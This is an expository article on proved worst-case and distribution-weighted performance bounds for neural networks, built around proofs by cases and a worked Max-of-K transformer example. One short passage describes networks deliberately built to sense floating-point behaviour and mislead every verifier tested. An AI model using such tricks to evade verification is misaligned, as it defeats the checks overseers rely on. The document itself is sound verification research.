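# Worst-case and weighted guarantees of model performance: proofs by cases and how they adapt to the input distribution

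## What it means to guarantee a model's performance

A performance guarantee for a machine-learning model is a mathematically proven limit on how badly the model can perform. The proof applies to the trained model, with one fixed set of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, often called the network's weights). Some guarantees cover every input the model could receive, while others cover average performance over inputs that arrive with stated probabilities.

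The idea of guaranteeing a model's performance comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science in which people prove that a program meets its specification instead of testing it on examples. Most verification of neural networks has checked whether a model gives the same answer throughout a small neighbourhood of one chosen input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, sought to prove a bound on how a particular trained network performs over its whole range of inputs.

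### The model, its inputs and its loss

A model is a function M that takes an input x from a set X of allowed inputs and returns an output M(x). For example, X could contain every list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and the correct output could be the largest number in the list. Gross and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) on this task. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 such lists, few enough for a computer to go through them all. When a model's output depends partly on chance, as a chatbot's usually does, the random seed can count as part of the input, so that M is still a function. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) treats randomized programs this way.

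An input distribution D gives each input x a probability D(x), and the probabilities add up to 1. Under the uniform distribution, every list of four numbers has probability 1/16,777,216, but the inputs a model receives in practice are rarely uniformly distributed.

The loss ℓ(x) is a number for how bad the model's output is on x. For accuracy, the loss is 0 if the output is right and 1 if it is wrong. Other scales are possible: a medical assistant's fatal dosing error might have a loss of 1,000 where a clumsy sentence has a loss of 1. The expected loss is the average of these numbers, with each input counted according to its probability:

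L(M, D) = Σ D(x) · ℓ(x), summed over every x in X.

With the 0-or-1 loss, the expected loss is the probability of a wrong answer. The transformers in the example were right on 99.92% of lists on average. A network with exactly that accuracy gets about 13,400 lists wrong, and its expected loss under the uniform distribution is 0.0008. If someone sends it only those lists, D changes and the same network has an expected loss of 1.

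Some papers prove upper bounds on loss, while Gross and colleagues prove lower bounds on accuracy. Accuracy is 1 minus the expected 0-or-1 loss, so "accuracy is at least 95%" and "expected loss is at most 0.05" mean the same thing. From here on, a bound means an upper limit on loss unless accuracy is named.

### Three statements about one model

The most familiar statement about a model's performance is a measured average. A tester draws n inputs, runs the model on them and reports the mean loss. This takes little effort and works for any model, but it carries sampling error, which matters most when failures are rare. If the tester sees no failures, the data are still consistent, at 95% confidence, with any failure rate p for which (1 − p)ⁿ is at least 0.05. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to tests of harmful chatbot behaviour. A clean result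 on 520 prompts allows a harm rate of up to 0.57%, and a clean result on 2,100 prompts allows up to 0.14%. The smaller test also does little to distinguish a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000, both below its limit, because a clean result is 0.77 times as likely at the first rate as at the second.

Testing on more samples strengthens a guarantee only slowly. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports tests of language models on a million arithmetic problems generated from templates, and even when a model made no mistakes, the confidence interval for its failure rate reached up to 0.00053%. Ray and Thakkar calculate that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by plain sampling takes about three billion runs without a failure. Cleverer sampling can reduce these numbers. But they are all valid only if the test inputs come from the distribution the model will receive in use,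 which has to be established separately and is often the harder task.

An average also doesn't show how the failures are distributed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that most people find easy. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues used the same answers to estimate how often a model would answer all four variants in a family correctly four times each. The five models averaged 86% on this measure. A model that misses one variant once in six tries, and makes no other mistakes, scores only a third for that family, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four answers out of six avoid the wrong one.

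The size of the drop suggests that errors recur on particular questions rather than occurring at random. The five models' average error on a single try was about 3.1%. If errors were random, sixteen correct answers in a row would happen about 60% of the time. If every error instead fell on a question that the model always gets wrong, with no more than one such question in a family, the score would be about 87%. The measured score was 86%, and Kelly and colleagues found that among the twelve best models, most of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. A single-try average of 97% is consistent with either pattern, but a user whose work keeps producing one of the bad questions would get a wrong answer every time under the second pattern and only occasionally under the first. The percentages do not carry over to everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues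 kept only questions that at least one model had already failed.

The second kind of statement, a weighted guarantee, is a proved bound on the average, L(M, D) ≤ B. It has no sampling error or confidence level. Ray and Thakkar give a simple example with an ordinary program, a safety monitor that reads one whole number. Numbers of 50 or more make up 0.57% of the input distribution. An automated solver proves that the program handles every number below 50 correctly, so its failure rate is at most 0.57%, even if it fails on every number from 50 up.

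But what does happen from 50 upwards? The bound is equally true if the program handles all of those inputs correctly and if it fails on every one. A weighted guarantee has this gap in general, and the formula for expected loss shows how wide it is. Losses are never negative, so no single term of the sum can exceed the total, which means D(x) · ℓ(x) ≤ B and therefore

ℓ(x) ≤ B / D(x).

A bound B on the average loss under D also limits the loss on any single input to B divided by that input's probability. This limit can be useful for a common input. But for one of 16,777,216 equally likely lists, B = 0.001 only limits the loss to 16,777, and the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. To rule out an error on even one list, B would have to be below 0.00000006. The guarantee is also specific to D and may fail under another distribution.

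The third statement is a worst-case guarantee: ℓ(x) ≤ B for every x in X. It is the strongest of the three. An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so a worst-case guarantee implies L(M, D) ≤ B for every distribution D over X. The guarantee covers even rare inputs in X, but not an input that was overlooked when X was defined, such as a list of five numbers.

Worst-case guarantees are often false. If a network gets even one of the 16,777,216 lists wrong, the best true worst-case bound on a 0-or-1 loss is 1, the same as for a network that is always wrong. Standard verification checks whether the failure set, the set of inputs on which a program fails, is empty. A counterexample shows that it isn't, but gives no information about how much probability the set has under D, which is what Ray and Thakkar want to know. In their example, testers find that an aircraft's terrain warning system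 sounds too late for one combination of altitude, descent rate and terrain. The worst-case guarantee is then lost, but the certifying authority still needs to know how often that combination occurs across the fleet. Trained networks nearly always make some mistakes, so a bound on their average loss is often the only one of the two guarantees that can be both true and useful.

### What a proof about a trained network consists of

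In the form that Gross and colleagues use, a proof about a trained network's performance has two parts. The first is a computation C that takes the network's parameters and returns a number. The second is an argument Q, written in ordinary mathematics, that this number is a valid bound, meaning that L(M′, D) ≤ C(M′) for any network M′ of the given design, whatever its parameters. The complete proof for one network is Q together with the record of running C on that network's parameters.

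A toy example shows both parts, C and Q. Let the "network" have two parameters, a and b, and compute M(x) = ax + b for inputs x between 0 and 1. Let the loss be the size of the output, |ax + b|. One possible C returns |a| + |b|, and the argument Q is that |ax + b| can never exceed this sum when x is between 0 and 1. Suppose training ends at a = 3 and b = −2. C then returns 5, while the true worst loss is 2, at x = 0, and the average loss over uniformly distributed inputs is 5/6. The bound is correct but rather loose, because the argument allows for a and b having the same sign, whereas here their signs are opposite and ax and b partly cancel. A second strategy returns the larger of |b| and |a + b|, with the argument that the loss always peaks at one end of the interval. For this network, it gives exactly 2.

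Gross and colleagues designed their computations using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's parameters into an algorithm that people can follow. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the same set-up as a verifier program that receives the parameters and an explanation of the network and returns a worst-case bound. Such explanations are often partly wrong, but Q must hold for any parameters, whether or not the explanation is right, so a mistake can only make the bound that C returns weaker, not false. The same Q also applies to a retrained network, so only C has to be run again. Gross and colleagues reused their Q across 151 networks trained from different random starting points.

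Nearly all of a proof's length is in the record of running C, because Q is short compared with the list of parameters. Gross and colleagues therefore measure proof length in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs.

### Soundness

A proof method is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true statement of the kind it deals with (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). Both strategies for the toy network are sound. Only the second is complete for worst-case bounds, because the first can never certify the true statement that the loss is at most 2.

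Soundness is always relative to a description of the network, and Szász and colleagues' main point is that the usual description is slightly wrong. Proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision and need rounding, so the result can depend on the order of operations. In standard double precision with downward rounding, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Parallel hardware may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect such features of the machine they run on and change their behaviour accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

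That is a deliberate attack, and rounding may not invalidate the bounds for a network nobody has tampered with. Still, a full proof has to account for rounding error. Gross and colleagues would add one error term, ε, for running C in floating point and another, ε′, for running the network in floating point, giving a final bound of B + ε + ε′. They expect existing methods to supply both terms but left that work for later, so their published bounds strictly apply only to the idealised network.

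### The two extremes: brute force and the trivial proof

The most direct choice of C is to run the network on every input in X and add up the losses, each multiplied by its probability. Q is then almost trivial, because C computes the expected loss by definition. The bound from this brute-force proof is exact, and the same computation also gives the worst-case loss. But the proof can be very long. For lists of four numbers it takes about 2⁴⁷ FLOPs, or 140 trillion, which is manageable. For lists of twenty numbers, Gross and colleagues estimate 2¹⁴⁸ FLOPs, about 2⁷⁰ times what it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020. That is infeasible, even though the task is only to find the largest of twenty small numbers.

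At the other end, C can ignore the parameters and return 1. Q is then just the observation that a 0-or-1 loss never exceeds 1. This proof is sound, takes essentially no computation and holds for every network, including those that are always wrong. The bound is vacuous because it only guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%.

Proofs of practical interest lie between the two. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies for the largest-number task, including brute force, and the shorter proofs generally gave looser bounds. A proof must cover many inputs with a single calculation to be much shorter than brute force and still give a bound well below 1.

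## Splitting the inputs, bounding each case and adding up

A proof by cases is the usual way to cover many inputs with one calculation. It divides the inputs into groups, finds an upper bound on the loss that holds throughout each group, and adds up the bounds, weighting each by how often its group occurs.

Suppose a hospital uses a network to calculate drug doses. The loss for a patient is the size of the dosing error as a fraction of the correct dose, capped at 1, so a dose that is 2% too high has a loss of 0.02. The hospital's engineers divide the patients into four cases by age. They prove limits on the loss for adults, children and infants, but not for premature newborns, so the only limit for that case is the cap of 1.

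| Case | Weight | Limit on every patient's loss | Weight × limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| Children | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| Infants | 0.019 | 0.10 | 0.0019 |
| Premature newborns | 0.001 | 1 | 0.0010 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.0054 |

The total of 0.0054 is a proved limit on the hospital's average loss.

### Why the sum is a valid bound

Each input belongs to exactly one of the cases X₁, …, Xₖ. The weight wᵢ of case Xᵢ is the sum of D(x) over the inputs in Xᵢ, and its bound Bᵢ satisfies ℓ(x) ≤ Bᵢ for every x in Xᵢ.

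The expected loss is the sum of D(x) · ℓ(x) over all inputs. Since every input is in exactly one case, adding up case by case gives the same result. Within case Xᵢ, replacing each ℓ(x) by Bᵢ can only increase the sum, because probabilities are never negative. After the replacement, Bᵢ is a common factor:

Σ D(x) · ℓ(x) ≤ Bᵢ · Σ D(x) = wᵢBᵢ, summed over every x in Xᵢ.

Adding the cases together gives the central inequality:

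L(M, D) ≤ w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … + wₖBₖ.

The cases have to cover every patient. If the engineers forgot a group, the derivation would have no limit for it, and they could fix this by adding the group as a case with a limit of 1. If cases overlap, counting a patient twice makes the total larger than necessary, but the total is still a valid bound because losses are never negative.

Brute force and the trivial proof are the two extremes of this scheme. Brute force makes every input its own case, with Bᵢ equal to the measured loss, so the inequality becomes an equality. The trivial proof has a single case containing every input.

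The weights also have to be calculated without visiting every input, or the method saves no work. Sometimes counting is enough, as with the case "the largest number is 63" under the uniform distribution over lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. That case contains 64⁴ − 63⁴ = 1,024,255 lists, so its weight is about 0.061. A hospital would have to estimate its weights from records, and any error carries over into the bound. If premature newborns were really 0.2% of patients, with correspondingly fewer adults, the total would be about 0.0064.

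With the 0-or-1 loss, a bound that holds for every input in a case is effectively either 0 or 1, because any bound below 1 rules out a wrong answer. The weighted sum is then the total weight of the cases that the proof has not certified. The 0.57% bound for Ray and Thakkar's safety monitor is such a sum, with one uncertified case. Gross and colleagues obtain their accuracy bounds the same way, by counting the lists in certified cases and dividing by the total number of lists.

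### The largest per-case bound holds for every distribution

The input distribution affects the inequality only through the weights. In Gross and colleagues' code, one function bounds performance on a restricted group of inputs, and a separate, much simpler one combines the results.

Let B_max be the largest of the per-case bounds. The weighted sum is an average of the per-case bounds, so it never exceeds B_max. The worst-case guarantee L(M, D) ≤ B_max therefore holds for every distribution D.

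Conversely, if B bounds the average loss under every distribution, it also bounds the loss on every input. For any input x, one of those distributions always produces x, and the average loss under it is ℓ(x). *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a review of methods for making decisions when the probabilities are uncertain, gives the general result that the highest average loss over all distributions on a set equals the highest loss on the set.

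A case that covers one patient in a thousand makes the hospital's worst-case bound 1, which is vacuous. If all four cases were equally common, the weighted bound would be 0.28. Suppose the engineers then prove a bound of 0.05 for premature newborns.

| Distribution | Bound before | Bound after |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's own | 0.0054 | 0.00445 |
| Four equally common cases | 0.28 | 0.043 |
| Any distribution (worst case) | 1 | 0.10 |

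The same proof work lowers the hospital's own bound by 18% and the worst-case bound by 90%. The worst-case bound is now 0.10, the limit for infants. If the engineers had instead reduced the limit for infants from 0.10 to 0.05 and left the limit for premature newborns at 1, the hospital's bound would also have dropped to 0.00445, because either change lowers it by 0.00095 (0.019 × 0.05 for infants, 0.001 × 0.95 for premature newborns). But the worst-case bound would have stayed at 1.

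The equal-weight bound depends on how someone drew the boundaries between cases, so equal weighting isn't neutral. Splitting adults into two cases, men and women, changes this bound from 0.28 to 0.22, although the network and the proved limits are the same. The hospital's own bound and the worst-case bound don't change.

The per-case bounds are worth keeping after they are added up, because they can limit the share of patients with a large error more tightly than the bound on the average loss can. If we know only that the average loss is at most 0.0054, Markov's inequality limits the share with a loss of τ or more to 0.0054/τ, which is 1.08% for τ = 0.5. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that no better limit follows from the average alone, since the loss could be exactly τ for that share of patients and 0 for everyone else. With the four per-case bounds, only premature newborns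 can have a loss above 0.10, so at most 0.1% of patients can have a loss of 0.5 or more.

### Limiting every member or only the average

The central inequality only needs a bound on the average loss within each case. If Aᵢ is such a bound for case Xᵢ under the distribution D, then L(M, D) ≤ Σ wᵢAᵢ. This version may be tighter, because the average loss in a case can be much smaller than the worst loss. But unlike Bᵢ, Aᵢ depends on how the probability is spread within the case.

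Suppose the hospital merges infants and premature newborns into one case, patients under one year old, with a weight of 0.02. The loss limit that holds for every patient in this case is 1, which raises the total bound to 0.0225. Bounding the average loss in the case gives a lower total. Infants make up 19 in 20 of these patients, so the average loss is at most (0.019 × 0.10 + 0.001 × 1) / 0.02 = 0.145, and the total bound returns to 0.0054.

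The hospital then opens a neonatal unit. Patients under one still make up 2% of the total, so the merged version's weights don't change, but half of these patients are now premature. Their average loss could be as high as 0.55 and the hospital's as high as 0.0135, so 0.0054 is no longer a valid bound. With four separate cases, the engineers update the two weights for patients under one to 0.01 each and get the correct bound, 0.0135. The limit of 0.10 for infants also remains valid whichever infants arrive, because it holds for each of them.

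Average accuracy within each group gives a guarantee when the mixture of groups changes, but not when the images within a group change. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, combined photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with backgrounds of water or land, which gave four groups. An image classifier trained in the standard way was right on 97.3% of test images overall but on only 60.0% in its worst group. If the mixture of groups changes but each group keeps the same make-up, the highest possible average loss is that of the worst group, and on the measured figures the accuracy would not fall below 60%. But if a user photographs only one species, and the network gets that species wrong, the accuracy can fall to 0% even though every image still belongs to one of the four groups.

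Smaller cases leave less room for such changes. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the input space into small cells and estimate how robustly a classifier gives the correct label in each. They then take the same weighted sum, with these estimates in place of proved limits and weights from the operational profile, which is the reliability engineering term for the input distribution in use. The result is an estimated probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level. This method avoids the difficulty of proving anything about a cell, but its result lacks the certainty of a proof.

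### Bounding a case without visiting every member

A per-case bound has to hold for every input in the case, and there may be millions of them or infinitely many. Checking them one at a time would be brute force again. Instead, a proof can identify a few extreme inputs and show that no other input in the case is worse.

The tighter strategy for the toy network M(x) = ax + b evaluates the loss only at x = 0 and x = 1. These two inputs are enough because the output at any x between them equals (1 − x) · b + x · (a + b), a weighted average of the outputs at the two ends, and so lies between those two outputs.

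Real networks rarely have such convenient extremes, and the remedy is a relaxation. It replaces the members of a case with a larger set of relaxed inputs, which may include combinations that no real input can produce, and assigns each relaxed input z a pessimistic loss h(z). In the general form that Gross and colleagues give, restated here for losses, the proof has three steps:

1. Match every real input x in the case to one or more relaxed inputs, and prove that at least one of them has h(z) ≥ ℓ(x).
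2. Choose a small set of extreme relaxed inputs, and prove that if h is at most Bᵢ on all of these, it is at most Bᵢ on every relaxed input.
3. Evaluate h on the extreme inputs and take the largest value as Bᵢ.

The matching and the claim about extremes are part of the argument Q, and only the evaluation is part of the computation C. Gross and colleagues call these relaxations convex, because in a convex problem any point that small changes can't improve is the best overall. An ordinary optimiser would search for that point step by step for each network. Here the general theorem identifies the candidates in advance, so C only has to insert the network's parameters and compare the results.

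The looser strategy for the toy network, which returned |a| + |b|, is a relaxation of this kind. Its relaxed inputs are pairs (x, s), where s is either 1 or −1, and h(x, s) = |ax + sb|. Each real input x corresponds to the pair (x, 1), where h equals the true loss. But with a = 3 and b = −2, the pair (1, −1) has h = |3 + 2| = 5 and corresponds to no real input. The relaxation is sound because it covers every real input, but it is loose because the pair with the largest h is not a real input.

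Relaxations are worthwhile when they let a calculation treat parts of the network separately. Suppose the loss is f(p, q) + g(q, r), where p, q and r each take 64 values. Trying every combination takes 64³ = 262,144 evaluations. Finding the largest f and the largest g separately takes 2 × 64² = 8,192, and the sum of these two maxima is never below the true maximum. The sum may well be above the true maximum, because f might peak at q = 10 and g at q = 50. A relaxed input here can give q one value in f and a different value in g.

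How much to relax is a matter of judgement, and Gross and colleagues describe a relaxation that gives an accuracy bound of 0%. Their transformers use attention, which takes a weighted average of contributions from the numbers in the list, with weights that depend on the numbers. An average never exceeds the largest value in it, so the obvious relaxation is to allow any weights. The worst case then puts all the weight on the most misleading number and none on the largest one, which the network is supposed to report.

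They therefore looked for a relaxation that contains every weighting the network can produce, but whose extremes are closer to real behaviour and still take little computation. They based the extreme examples on lists with at most three different numbers, which they call pure sequences. They kept the crude relaxation only for the small part of the output that depends on the numbers' positions in the list. For that part, a relaxed input is a list together with one of its four positions, which gets all the positional weight. Each real list matches four relaxed inputs, and at least one of them is as bad as the real list or worse.

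### Lower bounds and other losses

The same derivation also gives a lower limit. If every input in Xᵢ has a loss of at least bᵢ, then the average loss is at least Σ wᵢbᵢ. A proof that every infant gets a dose at least 3% off would show that the hospital's average loss is at least 0.00057, with 0.0054 still the upper limit. With the 0-or-1 loss, a lower limit on the average loss gives an upper limit on accuracy.

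Gross and colleagues publish only lower bounds on accuracy, but most of their theorems already bound the relevant quantities from above and below, and they expect most of the others to need little more than swapping minima and maxima. An upper bound would help to measure how loose the lower bound is when brute force takes too much compute, but it may not be very informative for an accurate network. With a 0-or-1 loss, a proof can bring the upper bound below 100% only by showing that the network gets every input in some case wrong. One known error, treated as its own case, lowers the bound by only 1/16,777,216 under the uniform distribution.

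Changing the loss function leaves the weighted sum as it is but requires new per-case bounds. Sometimes most of the work carries over. The transformers give each of the 64 possible answers a score and choose the answer with the highest. Let Δⱼ be the score of wrong answer j minus the score of the right answer. The network is right when every Δⱼ is negative. Log-loss, a common training objective, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, and it depends on the same differences:

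log-loss = log(1 + Σ exp(Δⱼ)), summed over the 63 wrong answers.

A proof that limits the differences Δⱼ throughout a case therefore limits both losses. If every wrong answer scores at least 10 below the right one, the log-loss is at most 0.0029. If the proof shows only that the differences are negative, and not how large they are, the accuracy is still 100% but the log-loss could be anything up to log 64, or about 4.16.

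Uncertified cases are a bigger problem for log-loss than for accuracy. With accuracy, a proof can count every input in an uncertified case as wrong, which lowers the bound by at most the weight of the case. Log-loss has no maximum, so if a case has no finite limit, the whole weighted sum is infinite, however rare the case is. Even a finite limit can weaken the bound considerably if it is crude. If the proof shows only that no wrong answer scores more than 50 above the right one, the log-loss could be about 54, and a case with a weight of 0.001 would add 0.054 to the bound. Gross and colleagues say that their brute-force proof and the longer of their case-based proofs already compute what is needed to bound log-loss. Their shorter proofs don't certify lists where the second-largest number is too close to the largest, so those lists would need a separate bound for log-loss.

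*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) defines the loss as the distance between the network's final activations (its internal numerical values) and a target, rather than in terms of right and wrong answers. The proof relies on a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared set of features. The distance from the network's output to the target is at most the distance from the output to the reconstruction plus the distance from the reconstruction to the target. The second distance is easy to compute, and the proof bounds the first layer by layer. If the error entering a layer is at most ε and the layer can stretch distances by at most a factor K, the error leaving it is at most Kε plus the new error that the reconstruction introduces there. If the resulting bound on the loss holds for every input in a case, it can serve as Bᵢ. With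 current crosscoders, the bounds for a whole model are still vacuous, but those for a single multi-layer perceptron layer, one of the building blocks of a transformer, are not.

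## A full example: proofs about transformers that find the largest number

Gross and colleagues obtained useful bounds for whole networks by starting with very small ones. They wanted to know whether formal reasoning about a trained network could ever take less computation than running it on every input, and they chose the simplest task on which they could test this. Verification takes a lot of effort even for ordinary software, and people have verified only a few large programs, none of them comparable to a large transformer.

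Max-of-K is the task of finding the largest number in a list of K numbers, with K = 4 in the main experiment. Each of the 151 networks has about 8,300 parameters and took less than one CPU-hour to train on 384,000 random lists, which is less than 2.5% of the possible lists.

### How the networks find the largest number

A transformer represents each number in the list (each "token") as a vector, and attention combines these vectors. The networks here have one layer with one attention mechanism and little else. They give their answer at the last position in the list, and the number there also determines how much attention each number in the list gets. For example, in the list 12, 50, 31, 20, the final number, 20, determines the attention, and the right answer is 50.

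Such a simple network can be rewritten as five lookup tables by multiplying its parameter matrices together in advance.

| Lookup table | Size | What it contains | What it looks like after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to numbers | 64 × 64 | How strongly each final number attends to each number | Rises steadily with the number attended to, and hardly depends on the final number |
| Attention to positions | 64 × 4 | How strongly each final number attends to each position | Differences between positions are small |
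| Copying | 64 × 64 | What attending to a number adds to the score of each answer | Raises the number's own score most |
| Position effect | 4 × 64 | What attending to a position adds to the score of each answer | Very small |
| Direct path | 64 × 64 | What the final number adds to each score without attention | Small, with a slight preference for larger answers |

For a list t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄, the network first adds the entries from the two attention tables to get an attention score sᵢ for each position. A function called softmax turns these scores into weights:

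αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃) + exp(s₄)).

The weights are positive and add up to 1. The score of answer j is then

direct(t₄, j) + Σ αᵢ · [copy(tᵢ, j) + position(i, j)], summed over the four positions,

and the network's output is the answer with the highest score.

With the trained tables, the network in effect attends to the largest number and copies it. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the attention score rises by about 1.2 when the number increases by one. Because softmax uses exponentials, each number gets about 3.3 times the weight of a number that is one smaller. In the list 12, 50, 31, 20, the 50 gets billions of times the weight of the 31. When all the attention goes to the largest number, the right answer usually scores at least 7 points higher than every other answer.

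The algorithm has two weaknesses. If a list contains one 50 and one 49, and the other numbers are much smaller, the 49 still gets nearly a quarter of the attention. The copying table also fails for the numbers from 0 to 5, where some other answer scores at least as high as the number itself. The network had few chances to learn to copy these numbers in training. Only 1,296 of the 16,777,216 possible lists consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 5, so a typical training run included about 30 of them.

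### Why lists with three different numbers are enough

Unlike the brute-force proof, the next proof uses this algorithm. Gross and colleagues call this proof cubic because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, here 64³.

The cubic proof sorts the lists into 6,301 cases by three properties: the largest number, the final number, and how many of the other three places hold a number smaller than the largest. In one case, the largest number is 50, the final number is 20, and two of the other three places hold smaller numbers. The list 7, 33, 50, 20 belongs to this case. So does 33, 33, 50, 20, which is a pure sequence because its two free places hold the same number.

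Gross and colleagues proved that if the network is right on the pure sequence with two 7s and the one with two 33s, it is also right on the sequence with one of each. Their proof compares the signs of differences between scores, but there is a shorter explanation.

Consider one wrong answer, say 49. Let v(x) be the amount by which attending to x raises the score of 49 relative to that of 50, and let A(x) be the exponential of x's attention score. Ignoring positions for the moment, the total effect of attention is a fraction, with the sum of all the v(x)A(x) on top and the sum of all the A(x) on the bottom. Write N and D for what the 50 and the 20 together add to the top and the bottom. The two free places can hold x twice, y twice, or one of each:

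- x and x: (N + 2v(x)A(x)) / (D + 2A(x))
- y and y: (N + 2v(y)A(y)) / (D + 2A(y))
- x and y: (N + v(x)A(x) + v(y)A(y)) / (D + A(x) + A(y))

The numerators of the first two fractions add up to twice the numerator of the third, and the same is true of the denominators. The third fraction is therefore a weighted average of the first two, so it can't be larger than both. The direct path adds the same amount in all three lists because they share a final number. So if 49 scores below 50 in both pure lists, it also scores below 50 in the mixed list. The same holds for every other wrong answer, and repeating the argument pair by pair extends it to lists with more free places.

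Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), the slides for a talk, describes the same idea as a ranking. For a given largest number and final number, it ranks the smaller numbers by a score that combines how much attention each one attracts and how much harm that attention does. If the network succeeds when a bad number fills all the free places, it also succeeds when better-ranked numbers fill them.

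The order of the list matters slightly too, because attention differs a little between positions. Suppose the free positions are ranked by how much attention they attract, and a 50 sits between two 33s in that ranking. Swapping the 50 with one of the 33s makes the result worse and swapping it with the other makes it better, unless a swap changes nothing, in which case equal numbers can be grouped together without affecting the result. Since no swap can make the worst order worse, we can assume it has equal numbers next to each other in the ranking. That leaves only two arrangements to check, with the largest number in either the most favoured free positions or the least favoured ones. The proof handles the effect of position on the scores separately, using a cruder worst case.

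### Working through one case

The case with largest number 50, final number 20 and two smaller numbers elsewhere contains 7,500 lists. The 50 can be in any of the first three places, and each of the two smaller numbers can be anything from 0 to 49, so there are 3 × 50² possibilities. For each candidate t from 0 to 49, the algorithm checks the pure sequence made of 50, t, t and 20:

1. Look up the attention scores of 50, t and 20, and compute the softmax weights for both arrangements.
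2. For each of these three numbers, look up the most that attending to it can raise any wrong answer relative to 50, including the worst position effect.
3. Average these amounts using the softmax weights, and keep the larger of the two results.
4. Add the most that the direct path from 20 can raise any wrong answer relative to 50.

If the total is negative, no wrong answer can beat 50, and t passes.

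The check is deliberately pessimistic because it picks the worst wrong answer separately for each part of the model. It may use 48 for attention to t and 63 for the direct path, although a real error requires a single wrong answer to score highest overall. Tracking each wrong answer separately would be more accurate, but it would take about 64 times as much work, and the proof would no longer be cubic.

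The figures that Gross and colleagues give for one network show roughly what happens. Suppose attending to 50 contributes −7, and attending to t contributes 43, which is about the typical spread between the highest and lowest scores that one number adds. This is a generous allowance for the harm that t can do. Leaving out the small direct and positional terms, the check gives:

| The two smaller numbers | Attention on 50 | Limit on a wrong answer's lead | Result |
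|---|---|---|---|
| 46 and 46 | 98.4% | −6.2 | Passes |
| 47 and 47 | 94.8% | −4.4 | Passes |
| 48 and 48 | 84.6% | +0.7 | Fails |
| 49 and 49 | 62.4% | +11.8 | Fails |

Every candidate below 46 also passes, so 48 of the 50 candidates pass. By the averaging argument, the network is right on every list in the case whose two smaller numbers are both among those 48. The algorithm adds these 3 × 48² = 6,912 lists to its count of correct lists, having run 50 checks instead of 7,500.

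The other 588 lists all contain a 48 or a 49, and the algorithm counts the network's answers on them as wrong, though many are probably right. For example, with the same figures, the list 48, 30, 50, 20 gives a limit of −2.8, so the network answers it correctly. But the algorithm checks only the version of this list with two 48s, which fails.

Which lists the algorithm certifies depends on the network. After the last case, it divides its total count by 64⁴, which gives every list equal weight. A different input distribution would need different weights in this step. For lists of four numbers, the loops make 178,816 checks, about one for every 94 lists.

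### Taking the worst over more things separately

Cubic growth in computation is manageable with a vocabulary of 64 tokens, but a language model's vocabulary may have 50,000 or more, and the cube of 50,000 is 125 trillion. Gross and colleagues therefore looked for "sub-cubic" proofs, which require computation that grows more slowly.

The main saving comes from using a single check to cover all the smaller numbers, instead of checking each candidate t. For each case, the proof specifies a gap g and considers only lists whose smaller numbers are at least g below the largest. If the largest number is 50 and the gap is 3, the smaller numbers can be anything from 0 to 47. The check finds the highest attention score among these numbers and, separately, the most harm that attending to any of them can do. If 47 has the highest attention score and 12 does the most harm, the check assumes a number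 that attracts as much attention as 47 and does as much harm as 12, although no such number exists.

The sub-cubic proof can be this pessimistic because attention falls off quickly for numbers below the largest. A number that would push a wrong answer up by 43 points under full attention adds only about 1.1 points when it is 3 below the largest number, and about 0.3 when it is 4 below. Which number does the most harm hardly matters at that distance, but it matters a lot when the two largest numbers are close together, and the proof doesn't cover those lists. In the network studied most closely, the gaps the proof relies on are mostly between 1 and 5, which leaves out about 6.9% of all lists.

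Somebody has to find good gaps first, and the obvious way of searching for them takes longer than the brute-force proof. This search doesn't count towards the length of the proof, which only has to state the gaps and check them. The finished proof can therefore take less computation to check than brute force, even if finding it took more. A badly chosen gap weakens the bound but can't make it false.

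The slides *guarantees driven mechanistic interpretability* give the number of sequences each proof examines as 16,777,216 for brute force, 1,048,576 for the cubic proof and about 65,536 for the sub-cubic one. The published algorithms skip impossible combinations, such as a final number greater than the largest number, so they need only 178,816 checks for the cubic proof and at most 6,301 for the sub-cubic one.

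Much of the remaining computation is multiplying out the lookup tables. Some of the sub-cubic proofs avoid part of this work by replacing a table with a simpler approximation and adding a limit on the error. Gross and colleagues tried five ways of handling the direct path, ten ways of handling the error in the attention table and two ways of combining the parts. Together, these options give 100 of their 102 strategies.

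### The bounds

The main results, averaged over the 151 networks, are:

| Proof | Proved accuracy | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% (exact) | 2⁴⁷ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2²¹ |

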